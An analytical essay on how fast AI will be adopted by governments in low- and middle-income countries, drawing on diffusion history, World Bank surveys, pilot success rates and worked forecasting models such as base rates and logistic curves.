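The average adoption lag was 42 years. Intensity outside the West averaged 47% of the Western level, and the gap was wider for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. The intensity figure is already adjusted for income, so the gap in technology per person is much larger. By a rough calculation, a country with a fifth of Western income per person and 47% of Western intensity would have about 9% as much of the technology per person.

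These differences could greatly affect living standards. Western incomes were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the economists' model, diffusion patterns alone would have multiplied the income gap by 2.9, or about 75% of the actual increase. The slow arrival of technology explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth.

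Their "intensity" combines reach and depth. For example, a country can have few telephone lines because few people own one or because offices rarely need a second. The chatbot data fit the pattern so far. Chatbots reached middle-income countries within months, but a much smaller share of people use them there than in high-income countries. Visits per user are similar across income groups, so the visible gap is mostly in reach. We don't know whether depth also differs, because visit counts don't distinguish a request for a joke from a request for a diagnosis.

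AI might still break the pattern. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged, and a free chatbot costs each new user far less than a telephone line or a tractor. But the historical trend would lead us to expect a short adoption lag anyway, so a short lag is weak evidence that use will become widespread or deep.

### Civil servants' own chatbots

Public employees can also start using chatbots without waiting for their employer. In the World Bank's early 2026 survey of governments, four of the 12 lower-middle-income agencies that answered (33%) had organisation-wide licences for generative AI, and none of the 12 low-income agencies did. Across the two groups, only 17% had formal guidelines for using such tools, while 48% were drafting them. In richer economies, 54% had guidelines.

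Without licences, staff who use AI at work mostly use tools that their employer has neither supplied nor approved. Nobody has good figures for how common this is in poorer countries' governments. The closest evidence is a 2024 UNESCO survey, cited by the World Bank, of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries. It found that 44% had used AI tools for work and 9% had received guidance. If both shares refer to everyone surveyed, at least 35% had used AI without guidance, or about four in five of the users. The survey averaged fewer than six respondents per country, included rich countries, and may have overrepresented people interested in AI. But chatbots have improved and spread since 2024, so the share using them has probably grown.

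Employees may keep using unapproved chatbots even after their employer buys licences. In a study of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, nearly 70% preferred free public AI tools to their employer's, and almost half had uploaded their organisation's sensitive information to public platforms. A tax officer who pastes a taxpayer's file into a free chatbot might save an hour, but the tax authority then has no record of what the officer disclosed or how AI influenced the decision. On-screen warnings have had little effect because people soon stop noticing them.

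The World Bank suggests that governments learn what staff already use chatbots for, then supply approved tools for those tasks. Its example is BBVA, a large private bank that gave its first licences to its most motivated employees and let them help their colleagues. The number of users rose from 3,000 to 11,000 in about a year. A ministry with no money for licences can still ask its staff how they use chatbots.

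### What direct use can and can't change

A chatbot is most useful for work that one person does alone, such as drafting a letter, translating a leaflet or planning a lesson. A British trial of Microsoft's Copilot with more than 20,000 civil servants reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Few staff in a clinic with one nurse and a paper register spend as much of the day writing as civil servants do, so they would probably save less time.

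Faster desk work may not make a service faster. Suppose a pension claim takes 40 days because another agency is slow to confirm the applicant's employment record, while the clerk's own work takes two hours. If a chatbot halves that work, the applicant still waits almost 40 days. If the delay instead comes from a backlog of letters that clerks have yet to write, halving their work could shorten the wait considerably.

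A clerk's private chatbot can't retrieve an applicant's employment record, change who qualifies for a pension or pay it. For that, the agency would have to connect a model to its database, decide what the model may do and pay someone to check it. These steps run into the same budget, procurement and data problems that stop pilots, so forecasts need to treat individual and institutional use separately. Private use is also hard to supervise. Two clerks with different chatbots may give two applicants different answers about the same rule, and when a skilled user leaves, the office loses that person's methods.

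In health care, frequent use may not mean better decisions. Like the health workers in Kano, a nurse who consults a chatbot privately would have trouble telling good advice from bad, and nobody would be measuring the outcome.

Private use might still make official adoption easier later. American cities found it easier to change a message they already sent than to start a new one, and if most of a ministry's staff already draft letters with a chatbot, an approved version would similarly change an existing habit. However, those cities already had a budget and a responsible department for their letters, and a ministry doesn't gain either when its employees use chatbots on their own phones.

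Citizens can also ask a chatbot for information instead of going to a government office. The World Bank tested four leading language models on questions such as how to renew an identity card, covering 20 public services in 166 countries. The answers were generally better for countries whose governments were more advanced online. They also scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher, on a chart running from 6 to 10, for countries with English as their main official language, after allowing for income and other measures of government readiness. A government can improve these answers without a pilot by publishing clear pages that software can read, though that won't help the 2.2 billion people who are offline.

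The government still has to issue the card. The World Bank also tested AI agents, which navigate websites themselves instead of only answering questions. The agents' results depended mostly on how a country's government had built its websites, and were much harder to predict from the country's general progress online.

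## Could more capable AI remove the barriers?

More capable AI could lower the barriers that come from a shortage of skilled labour, because it can copy paper records, translate and write software far more cheaply than people can. Barriers that depend on somebody's permission or money would remain, since AI can't add a service to the national budget or give one agency the right to see another's files. How much AI would speed up a national rollout therefore depends on how much of the rollout's time is spent on work that AI can do.

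### Turning paper into data

Digitisation is probably the clearest gain. *Governments as Users*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, cites a study in which AI made digitising tables 50 times cheaper than outsourcing and cut the share of tables with structural errors from 61.4% to 0.35%. The study, *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data* (Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen, 2025), compared AI's cost with that of paying people to transcribe the tables, but compared its error rate with that of Amazon Textract, a commercial document-reading program. It therefore doesn't show that AI makes fewer structural errors than the people it would replace.

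The test used printed vehicle-registration tables from early twentieth-century America. The AI made a structural error in only one of the 285 tables kept back for testing. It copied 95.4% of the numbers exactly, got 3.3% wrong and missed 1.4%. Half of the wrong numbers were within about 5.5% of the true value. That accuracy would be good enough for adding up malaria cases by district but riskier for patient records. If each patient's row held ten numbers and errors fell at random, only about 62% of rows would have no errors (0.954^10 ≈ 0.62).

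Clinic registers are also often handwritten. *Unlocking the Archives* (2024) found that language models transcribed handwritten English documents about 1,500 times more cheaply than people, but with an error rate ten times higher than many professional services advertise. Today's newer models are probably much more accurate. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026), a review, says that reading handwriting used to require training a model on large sets of labelled examples, and that language models have transformed the digitisation of historical sources. A ministry would still need people to carefully transcribe a sample of its own registers, so that it could find and correct the AI's typical mistakes. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues used 79 tables for this, which a few clerks could manage.

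Better models can also spare governments the work of building their own. Singapore's SEA-LION project first planned to train language models for Southeast Asia from scratch, then switched to customising open models as better ones appeared.

### Building and maintaining software

*Governments as Users* reports that coding assistants saved British public-sector technical staff 56 minutes a day, and that Microsoft's Copilot saved civil servants 26 minutes. It calls the studies behind these figures randomised controlled trials, but the original reports describe no random assignment or comparison group. Both figures are averages of users' own estimates.

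In the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), staff chose a figure between 0 and 120 minutes for the time they saved. The main analysis used 424 survey responses, although staff had activated about 1,270 licences. If everyone who didn't respond saved nothing, the average would be about 19 minutes. The agency acknowledged that staff may have been too optimistic or counted the same time under more than one task. Users of the main tool, GitHub Copilot, accepted only 15.8% of the lines of code it suggested, though they may also have saved time by using it to look things up.

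The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) asked people to choose a range for the time they saved, from under five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. Only 7,115 of the 20,000 licence holders responded, so the pessimistic assumption that the rest saved no time would reduce the average saving from 26 minutes to about nine. *Governments as Users* credits AI coding tools with faster delivery across 53 Brazilian federal projects, but its only reference for this claim is the homepage of the government's IT company.

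These trials are also out of date. They ended by February 2025 and tested assistants that answered questions and suggested code as people typed. As of late 2026, AI agents can often complete, unaided, a programming task that would take a skilled developer a day. Such an agent could connect a new app to a national database or rewrite an obsolete reporting form. It could also do much of the work of the Ugandan technician who was moving old databases into DHIS2, leaving the technician to check the results.

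The checking would still take skill, because a software repair can pass every test and still be wrong. Coding agents might also make code harder to maintain, which *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) tests by measuring how well later agents perform on the changed code.

Cheaper programming would lower upkeep costs without eliminating them. Suppose a ministry pays US$250,000 a year to maintain a system, 40% of it for programming, and AI agents cut the programming bill by three-quarters. The total would fall by 30%, to US$175,000. The ministry would still need a budget line for maintenance and someone to catch repairs by the agents that broke other parts of the system.

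### Chatbots and agents on government websites

In a World Bank test in 166 countries, chatbots did better where governments were more advanced online. This suggests that better models will help less where governments publish little. If a government has never published the steps for renewing an identity card, even an excellent model has no reliable source for them. Chatbots also did better in English-speaking countries, but that advantage may shrink more easily, because the Bank thinks it might reflect the models' training data more than the quality of those countries' services.

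AI agents depended more on how each government had built its websites. Many of the Bank's suggested fixes are cheap, such as keeping links stable and stopping security software from blocking legitimate AI tools. More capable agents will probably cope with scans and confusing menus anyway, but they won't have the right to log in to a citizen's account unless the government creates a way to authorise them.

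### Barriers that capability doesn't lower by itself

An AI agent can draft a data-sharing agreement in minutes, but a hospital or a parliament may take a year to approve it. More capable AI may also raise more legal questions, since an agent that pays pensions needs far more authority than a chatbot that explains them. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) suggests that governments could delegate whole processes to agents and concentrate on oversight and decisions, but that they would need better governance, redesigned processes and leadership to do so.

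Low prices make a service easier to fund, but the finance ministry still has to approve the money every year. A clinic without electricity can't charge a tablet, however good the software. AI that runs on a phone can reduce the need for a connection, but many people have no suitable phone. Morgan Fairless writes in an essay on hype cycles in development that only about one in four of the poorest people in sub-Saharan Africa owns a smartphone.

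Trust may be less of a problem in poorer countries, at least for now. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) cites a survey in which 78% of Indonesians thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 37% of Americans. The institute warns that optimism tends to be higher where people know less about AI, so it may not survive a scandal. General optimism doesn't guarantee support for a particular system. Fewer than half of the Bangladeshi households in the cash programme thought it was fair to choose recipients by their phone use. Some of the rest might accept a more accurate model, but others may object to the method itself.

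Better AI could increase resistance from officials who lose from change. Some officials in the Ethiopian land office bypassed its new system for personal gain, and a system better at spotting irregularities would have given them more reason to do so. Officials who are merely sceptical may be easier to persuade. *Governments as Users* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which AI training made deputy ministers more likely to allocate money to digitalisation. Their staff also became more supportive of AI, despite receiving no training.

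### How much faster would a rollout be?

The time saved depends on the share of rollout time spent on work that AI can speed up (p) and how many times faster AI makes that work (s). The new duration, as a fraction of the old one, is (1 − p) + p/s. If the work takes 20% of rollout time and AI makes it ten times faster, the new duration is 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82, a saving of 18%. If the work takes 50%, the new duration is 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55, a saving of 45%.

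| Share of the rollout that AI speeds up | Time saved if that work is ten times faster | Time saved if that work is instant | Length of a five-year rollout at ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 20% | 49 months |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 33 months |
| 80% | 72% | 80% | 17 months |

Once AI does this work ten times faster, additional speedups save little time. Further progress in AI would matter mainly if it let AI take over other parts of the rollout.

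Staff at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court used to take 40 minutes to assess whether an appeal had wider legal importance. An AI tool now does this one task in five seconds, but the appeal may still wait months for a judge.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a typical national rollout AI could speed up. For India's Kilkari service it was probably a small part, because much of the eight years went to a failed business model, negotiations and gradual expansion. It could be a much larger part for a back-office tool that one agency builds from its own records, such as the Kenyan courts' system for assigning mediators.

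The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a ministry has to wait for next year's budget and the programmers would finish before then anyway, speeding them up saves no time. But a team that can build a working version in a week may convince the finance ministry sooner, which would shorten a step that AI can't do.

### Extra work from AI

AI also creates maintenance work by finding security flaws in old software. In October 2026, developers released urgent fixes for flaws that researchers had found with AI in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. Government agencies in Europe and elsewhere took sites offline as a precaution, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). In one count, about 1.5 million of 2.6 million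 hosts ran PHP versions that had no fix, so their owners would have to upgrade. In Namibia, up to 1,310 of roughly 1,425 locally hosted websites could have been vulnerable, according to van der Walt's *PHP flaw threatens 92% of Namibian websites* (2026).

The number of software patches has grown quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Rushed patches can cause new failures. According to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the US director of national intelligence said that some systems had not restarted properly after PHP patches, though the government found no sign that that month's outages were linked.

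More capable AI makes neglect more dangerous. A ministry that lost its technicians could once risk leaving a database unmaintained for a few years, but attackers can now use AI to find and exploit its weaknesses. AI can also help defenders, partly by identifying the most urgent repairs, since attackers are known to have exploited only 1,363 of the 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026. But someone at the ministry still has to install the repairs and check that everything works.

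Inconsistent answers also create work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries, but they passed only 86% of sets on average when a pass required 16 correct answers, four for each question.

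The mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. If a model that was right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would pass only about 61% of 16-question sets (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). A ministry could therefore identify the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong and send those to staff. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, so services that rely on photographs or scanned forms may be especially prone to errors.

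These results probably exaggerate how unreliable models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that earlier models had got wrong. People answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly. But a model that consistently misreads a certain kind of form could affect everyone who submits one, rather than the single applicant affected by a clerk's mistake.

### Are earlier digital projects a fair comparison?

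There is a good case that more capable AI could remove some of the barriers that held back earlier tools. Those tools mostly passed on information and left the rest of the work to people. A text-message system could report that a clinic had run out of medicine, but somebody had to write its software, translate its training materials and answer users' questions. A shortage of people to do this work held many projects back, and AI can now do much of it. A ministry can also improve an AI service by switching to a better model, whereas a text-message service stays much the same until somebody rebuilds it.

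In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill adds that developing countries can benefit from small, cheap tools without large models or big data centres. The Tony Blair Institute argues that these countries also have fewer old systems to replace. It points to Germany and Japan, which caught up quickly in the nineteenth century by adopting technologies others invented.

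The argument for comparing AI with earlier technologies is that people made similar promises about them. According to Fairless, mobile phones and then blockchain (a type of shared digital ledger) generated enthusiasm but ran into the same physical and political obstacles, and AI is repeating the pattern. In a survey Fairless cites, about 60% of community-health-worker programmes run by non-profits used an AI tool, but only one of 28 reported meaningful integration with the public health system.

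Rich countries also struggle to scale AI pilots. The OECD finds that 35 of the 36 member governments it surveyed use AI somewhere, but that difficulty measuring its impact contributes to the spread of pilots with little potential to scale. Most of these governments have reliable electricity, money and access to the best models, so those advantages are evidently not enough. The German and Japanese example also supports this conclusion, because the Tony Blair Institute attributes those countries' success to reorganising state institutions. The institute itself lists weak institutions, data and power supplies among the main constraints on many governments today.

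Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of the health-worker programmes had probably adopted AI recently, and few new tools of any kind become part of a national system within a year or two. The argument about old systems is also weak, because Uganda had dozens of incompatible databases by 2012, and paper registers are an old system that someone has to replace.

The disagreement is largely about why earlier projects failed. Their record understates AI's prospects if they failed for lack of programmers and translators, but it is still a good guide if they failed because nobody with authority chose to continue them. The American cities' trials support the second explanation, because the messages cost very little and staff knew how to send them, yet the cities kept using only 27% of them. The past is therefore probably a fair guide to how long approvals and budgets take, but a poor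 guide to the cost of writing software or digitising records.

The comparison would become much weaker if agents could do the work of the permanent technical teams that most ministries lack. Agents can already do a lot of the programming. But somebody has to give them access to the ministry's systems and take responsibility for their mistakes, and a ministry that has lost its technical staff may have nobody able to do either.

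## How should forecasts of public-sector adoption change?

Forecasters should expect AI to spread fairly quickly among individual officials and small specialist teams, and much more slowly as a lasting service in clinics, schools and welfare offices. The evidence from pilots is mostly about these lasting services. A single forecast of "government adoption" mixes these uses, so it can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

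### What published forecasts predict

Most well-known AI forecasts concern what AI will be able to do or how it will affect the American economy. Very few contain a prediction that someone could check against actual AI use in a health ministry such as Malawi's.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for slow diffusion. They separate new methods, such as language models, from the products that companies build with them and from people's decisions to use those products. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods needn't cause a sudden change in the economy. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, because owners first had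 to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, and expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Public services make many decisions of this kind, so the finding is a reason to expect slow adoption there.

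But Narayanan and Kapoor describe only what they think is the median outcome, and have not tried to put probabilities on it. Their discussion of governments is mostly advice. An agency that rushes can lose public trust, as New York City did with a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, but one that waits too long may leave people to get tax and welfare advice from private chatbots. They note that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations, but don't forecast how long poorer ones will take. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, don't forecast this either.

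AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, takes nearly the opposite view of AI itself. In the faster of its two endings, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for such progress, although their median dates were somewhat later.

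In the scenario's one prediction about government adoption under ordinary conditions, the US Department of Defense starts buying more from the leading AI company in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration. So even people who expected extremely fast AI progress expected a department with an enormous budget to adopt it slowly. Officials in the scenario move faster once they see AI as a matter of national security, but few health or education ministries will face that pressure. The main timeline includes no forecast of adoption in poorer countries.

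The team has since changed its dates more than once. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that real progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

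Their method is little help in forecasting adoption by ministries, as its simplest version shows. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. No step in this calculation depends on whether a government can pay for the result. The team also made clear in August that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which would be a poor assumption about a ministry's budget process.

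Two of the scenario's clearest misses so far concern people's reactions to AI. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they wonder whether they chose the wrong survey to measure it. They also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and as far as they know it has not. Two misses don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that people who forecast AI well can still misjudge how institutions will act.

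Surveys of expert panels include more people but cover similar topics. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. An early round included 277 experts and 58 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Its questions included how many papers in physics, materials science and medicine would involve AI by 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes another round, which covered AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centres.

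The panel's most relevant forecast appears in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market question based on that forecast. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Measuring how much people use AI gives a very different impression from measuring how many people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The forecast covers all American employers, so it doesn't show how governments compare with companies.

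The panel could be wrong about AI's abilities and still be right about adoption. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A success well before 2040 would suggest that the panel's other capability forecasts are too slow. It would be much weaker evidence against the 18% figure for work hours, because a mathematical proof doesn't require thousands of offices to change how they work.

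Economists seem to make the same distinction. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked them about the United States in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but barely raised their growth forecasts, and many of their written explanations mentioned delayed diffusion.

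The World Bank's predictions for poorer countries are hard to test. In the main messages of its 2026 report, the Bank writes that "AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century". It also warns that AI's effects on productivity and growth will come slowly in countries without reliable infrastructure, good education and strong institutions. Both statements could be true, but the Bank doesn't specify how good a country's institutions must be or how slowly the effects will come, so almost any outcome would be compatible with one of them.

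### Starting from a base rate

Forecasters can use the record of past pilots to make more specific forecasts. They can start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, and then adjust for what is different this time. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for AI catastrophes partly because there is no useful group of similar past events. That objection is much weaker for digital pilots because governments and donors have run a great many of them, although few people kept good records.

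It is hard to choose which group of past projects a forecast should start from, because their success rates differ widely. The American cities kept using the tested message after 27% of their trials, 22% of the innovations in USAID's venture fund reached a million people, and none of Heeks's 11 African e-government projects fully succeeded. Zero out of 11 doesn't mean the chance of success is 0%. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample, gives 1 in 13, or about 8%. For a new AI tool in rural clinics, a starting estimate near the bottom of the range from 8% to 27% seems reasonable, because lasting national use is a stricter test than reaching a million users and a clinic tool needs far more money and staff than a letter.

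Adjusting a forecast for what is known about a pilot can matter more than the base rate it starts from. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 pilots become lasting national services, a base rate of 10%. By the time the grant ends, 80 of those 100 have a line in the ministry's budget, as do 180 of the 900 that later stop. The chance of becoming a lasting service is therefore 31% (80 in 260) for a pilot with a budget line and about 3% (20 in 740) for one without, a more than tenfold difference. An official could probably check for a budget line in an afternoon. Nobody seems to have collected the real numbers, though doing so would take little more than a list of old pilots and several years of budgets.

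Base rates could still mislead if AI turns out to be very different from earlier technologies. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than "normal" technologies do. A forecaster can allow for this and still use base rates. If there is a 20% chance that AI agents will soon do most of the work of a permanent technical team, and pilots would then succeed 30% of the time instead of 10%, the combined estimate is 14% (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1). Someone who puts the chance of such agents at 80% would get 26%. The two forecasters could then debate what agents can do inside a ministry, which is more useful than debating whether AI is "normal".

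### From one pilot to twenty

The main mistake to avoid is treating the failure rate of pilots as a forecast of how far a technology will spread. The numbers below are illustrative, and each is the chance that a pilot passes a stage if it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Chance now | Chance with better AI |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works in ordinary conditions | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A ministry adopts it after the pilot | 0.3 | 0.3 |
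| The ministry rolls it out nationally | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The service lasts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **The pilot passes all four stages** | **3%** | **5.4%** |

Better AI nearly doubles the pilot's chances, but they are still poor. Even a tool that always worked would give it only a 6% chance, because the probabilities of the other three stages multiply to 0.06. The ministry could achieve the same improvement with today's tool by doubling the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.6.

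The right-hand column assumes that better AI helps only at the first stage, which is probably too pessimistic. AI agents could also make a tool cheaper to connect to national databases and easier to maintain. If this raised the chances of passing the later stages to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the pilot's overall chance would be 10.8%, more than three times the original figure. A forecaster who expects AI to transform public services soon should therefore be able to explain which of the later chances will rise, and why.

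At least one success is much more likely across 20 pilots of the same kind of tool than in a single pilot. If each has a 3% chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%. If better AI raises each pilot's chance to 5.4%, the chance of at least one success rises to 67%. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that about 97% of pilots will fail and still expect a good chance that the country will end up with a lasting national service.

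One success can also spread far beyond where it began. The mobile-money service M-Pesa started with £1 million from a British government prize and £1 million from the phone company Vodafone. Fairless credits it with greatly expanding access to financial services in Kenya, and mobile money then spread to much of the world. DHIS2 spread from South African health districts to more than 80 national governments. Forecasters could not have predicted either result from a count of failed payment or health-data projects over the same years.

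### When pilots fail for the same reason

The 46% figure depends on the 20 pilots being independent. But pilots in one country share a health ministry, a finance ministry, a power grid and a set of laws. If one of these stops the first pilot, it may well stop the other 19.

If only one country in four has a ministry able to take over a new service, and each pilot has a 12% chance of success in those countries and no chance elsewhere, the average chance per pilot is still 3%. But a randomly chosen country is much less likely to have at least one success than if every pilot had an independent 3% chance.

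| Pilots in the country | Chance of at least one success if pilots are independent | Chance if they depend on the same ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 23% |
| 40 | 70% | 25% |
| 20, with better AI | 67% | 25% |

In the right-hand column, the chance would barely change even if donors doubled the number of pilots or developers greatly improved the tools. It can't exceed 25%, because three countries in four have no ministry that could take over the service.

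Shared causes also change what a forecaster should learn from failure. If pilots are independent and the 3% figure is right, the twenty-first pilot still has a 3% chance of success after 20 failures in a row. In the shared-ministry example, 20 failures make it very likely that the country is one of the three in four where no pilot can succeed, so the next pilot's chance falls to about 0.3%.

By the same reasoning, reforms are more valuable than they look from a single project. India's Aadhaar identity system, for example, used biometric technology that already existed, according to Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025). The difference was that one public authority set the standards and took responsibility for them, so banks and government agencies didn't each have to decide whether to trust the system. The country's UPI payment network, built on the same shared systems, now processes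 roughly 20 billion transactions a month. A forecaster who had counted failed identity pilots in separate agencies would have missed the effect of removing an obstacle they all faced.

Reality is probably somewhere between the two columns. The World Bank's e-government projects did better in countries with stronger institutions, which suggests that shared causes matter. But project scores also varied considerably within countries, and individual American cities adopted some tested messages while dropping others. So a country's past failures should lower the forecast for its next pilot, though by less than in the example. The reduction should be largest when the new pilot needs the same signature, budget or database that stopped the earlier ones.

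### Two curves that meet in year ten

Even a forecaster who knows that a technology has started to spread can't easily tell how far it will go. Forecasters often describe adoption with the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

- **A(t)** is the share of clinics, agencies or people using the technology in year t.
- **t** is the number of years since the technology became available.
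- **K** is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use it.
- **r** sets how steeply the curve rises. A higher r means a faster rise.
- **m** is the midpoint, the year when use reaches half of the ceiling.
- **exp** is the exponential function, so exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

The table compares two invented paths for an AI service in public clinics, both with r = 0.6. The delayed path starts later than the capped path (m = 11 rather than 6) but has a higher ceiling (K = 0.8 rather than 0.3).

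| Year | Delayed path | Capped path |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 11% |
| 8 | 11% | 23% |
| 9 | 19% | 26% |
| 10 | 28% | 28% |
| 12 | 52% | 29% |
| 15 | 73% | 30% |
| 20 | 80% | 30% |

A survey in year 10 would find about 28% of clinics using the service on either path, but ten years later the share would be 80% on one path and 30% on the other. Earlier results would be even more misleading, because in year 5 the service that will stall has five times as many users as the one that will reach most clinics.

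A second survey would help a great deal in telling the delayed path from the capped one. Between years 9 and 10, use grows by about ten percentage points on the delayed path but only two on the capped one. A ministry would therefore learn more about the future from a simple survey repeated every year than from one very detailed survey. In year 5, even two surveys would be less useful, because use is still growing on both paths and nobody can yet see the cap.

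The pilot record doesn't directly show which path is more likely. Most pilots end within a year or two, and their reports record whether the project continued, not what share of clinics used that kind of tool a decade later. The reasons pilots fail are more informative. Some stop because they lack something that is already on its way, such as affordable phones or software that handles a local language, which fits the delayed path. AI eye screening in Thailand followed that path, struggling at first and later doing well. So did DHIS2, which arrived late in Uganda and then spread quickly.

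Other pilots stop because nobody will pay for them every year or take responsibility for them. That fits the capped path, since waiting won't secure annual funding. The longer history of technology also fits that path. Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies have been arriving sooner in poorer countries, while the gap in how intensively countries use them has grown.

For front-end services, the capped path looks somewhat more likely in countries where ministries depend on donors to run their systems, because most of the obstacles that stopped earlier pilots there were about money and authority. For back-office tools, the delayed path seems more likely, perhaps with an earlier midpoint, because a ministry needs only a few trained people and one database. Both judgments are uncertain. A ceiling can also rise, for example if a government creates a permanent digital team, and adoption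 would then start to grow again.

A forecaster who is unsure which path adoption will follow should report both instead of averaging them. With a 60% chance of the capped path and a 40% chance of the delayed one, the average for year 20 is 50% of clinics, which matches neither path. For a ministry deciding how many technicians to train, it is more useful to know that adoption will probably be near 30% but could well be near 80%.

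### Five separate forecasts

In the slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives each stage of AI's spread its own measure. Benchmarks measure what models can do, tests with real workers measure whether products help, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure the later effects. Public-sector forecasts need to separate stages in a similar way, because a country could have thousands of officials using chatbots but no AI service that has continued after its grant ended.

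The table shows how a forecaster should adjust a single estimate for all public-sector AI in low- and middle-income countries to suit each type of use.

| What to forecast | Which way to move the estimate | Figure that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual use by officials | Up, but by less in low-income countries | Share of staff using a chatbot every working day, from an anonymous survey |
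| Official licences | Slightly up in middle-income countries, down in low-income ones | Share of agencies that renew at full price |
| Back-office systems | Up | Share of a system's results that staff act on, three years after launch |
| Front-end services | Down, unless the service uses an existing channel | Share of services still running on government money two years after the grant ends |
| Measured benefit | Down the most | Results for patients, pupils or claimants when government staff run the service |

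**Individual use.** Officials can open a free chatbot without asking for a budget, so most of the stages that stop pilots don't apply. Public administration also has more tasks that generative AI could automate or assist with than other sectors do, particularly in low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to the World Bank. This is a good reason to expect officials to use chatbots more than the general population does.

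Forecasts should specify how often people use the tools. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI at 62% in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, about 16% of everyone surveyed, used it every day. A forecast of "use" could therefore be off by a factor of four depending on the definition. In low-income countries, the last good estimate was that 0.7% of internet users were on ChatGPT. If the next comparable count is still below 2%, forecasters should drop the upward adjustment for those countries.

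Buying official AI licences is one of the easier ways for a ministry to adopt AI. It needs a contract, but no link to patient records and no new staff in the districts. In the World Bank's survey, some agencies in lower-middle-income countries already had organisation-wide licences and none in low-income countries did, but the groups were so small that this result should change the forecast only slightly.

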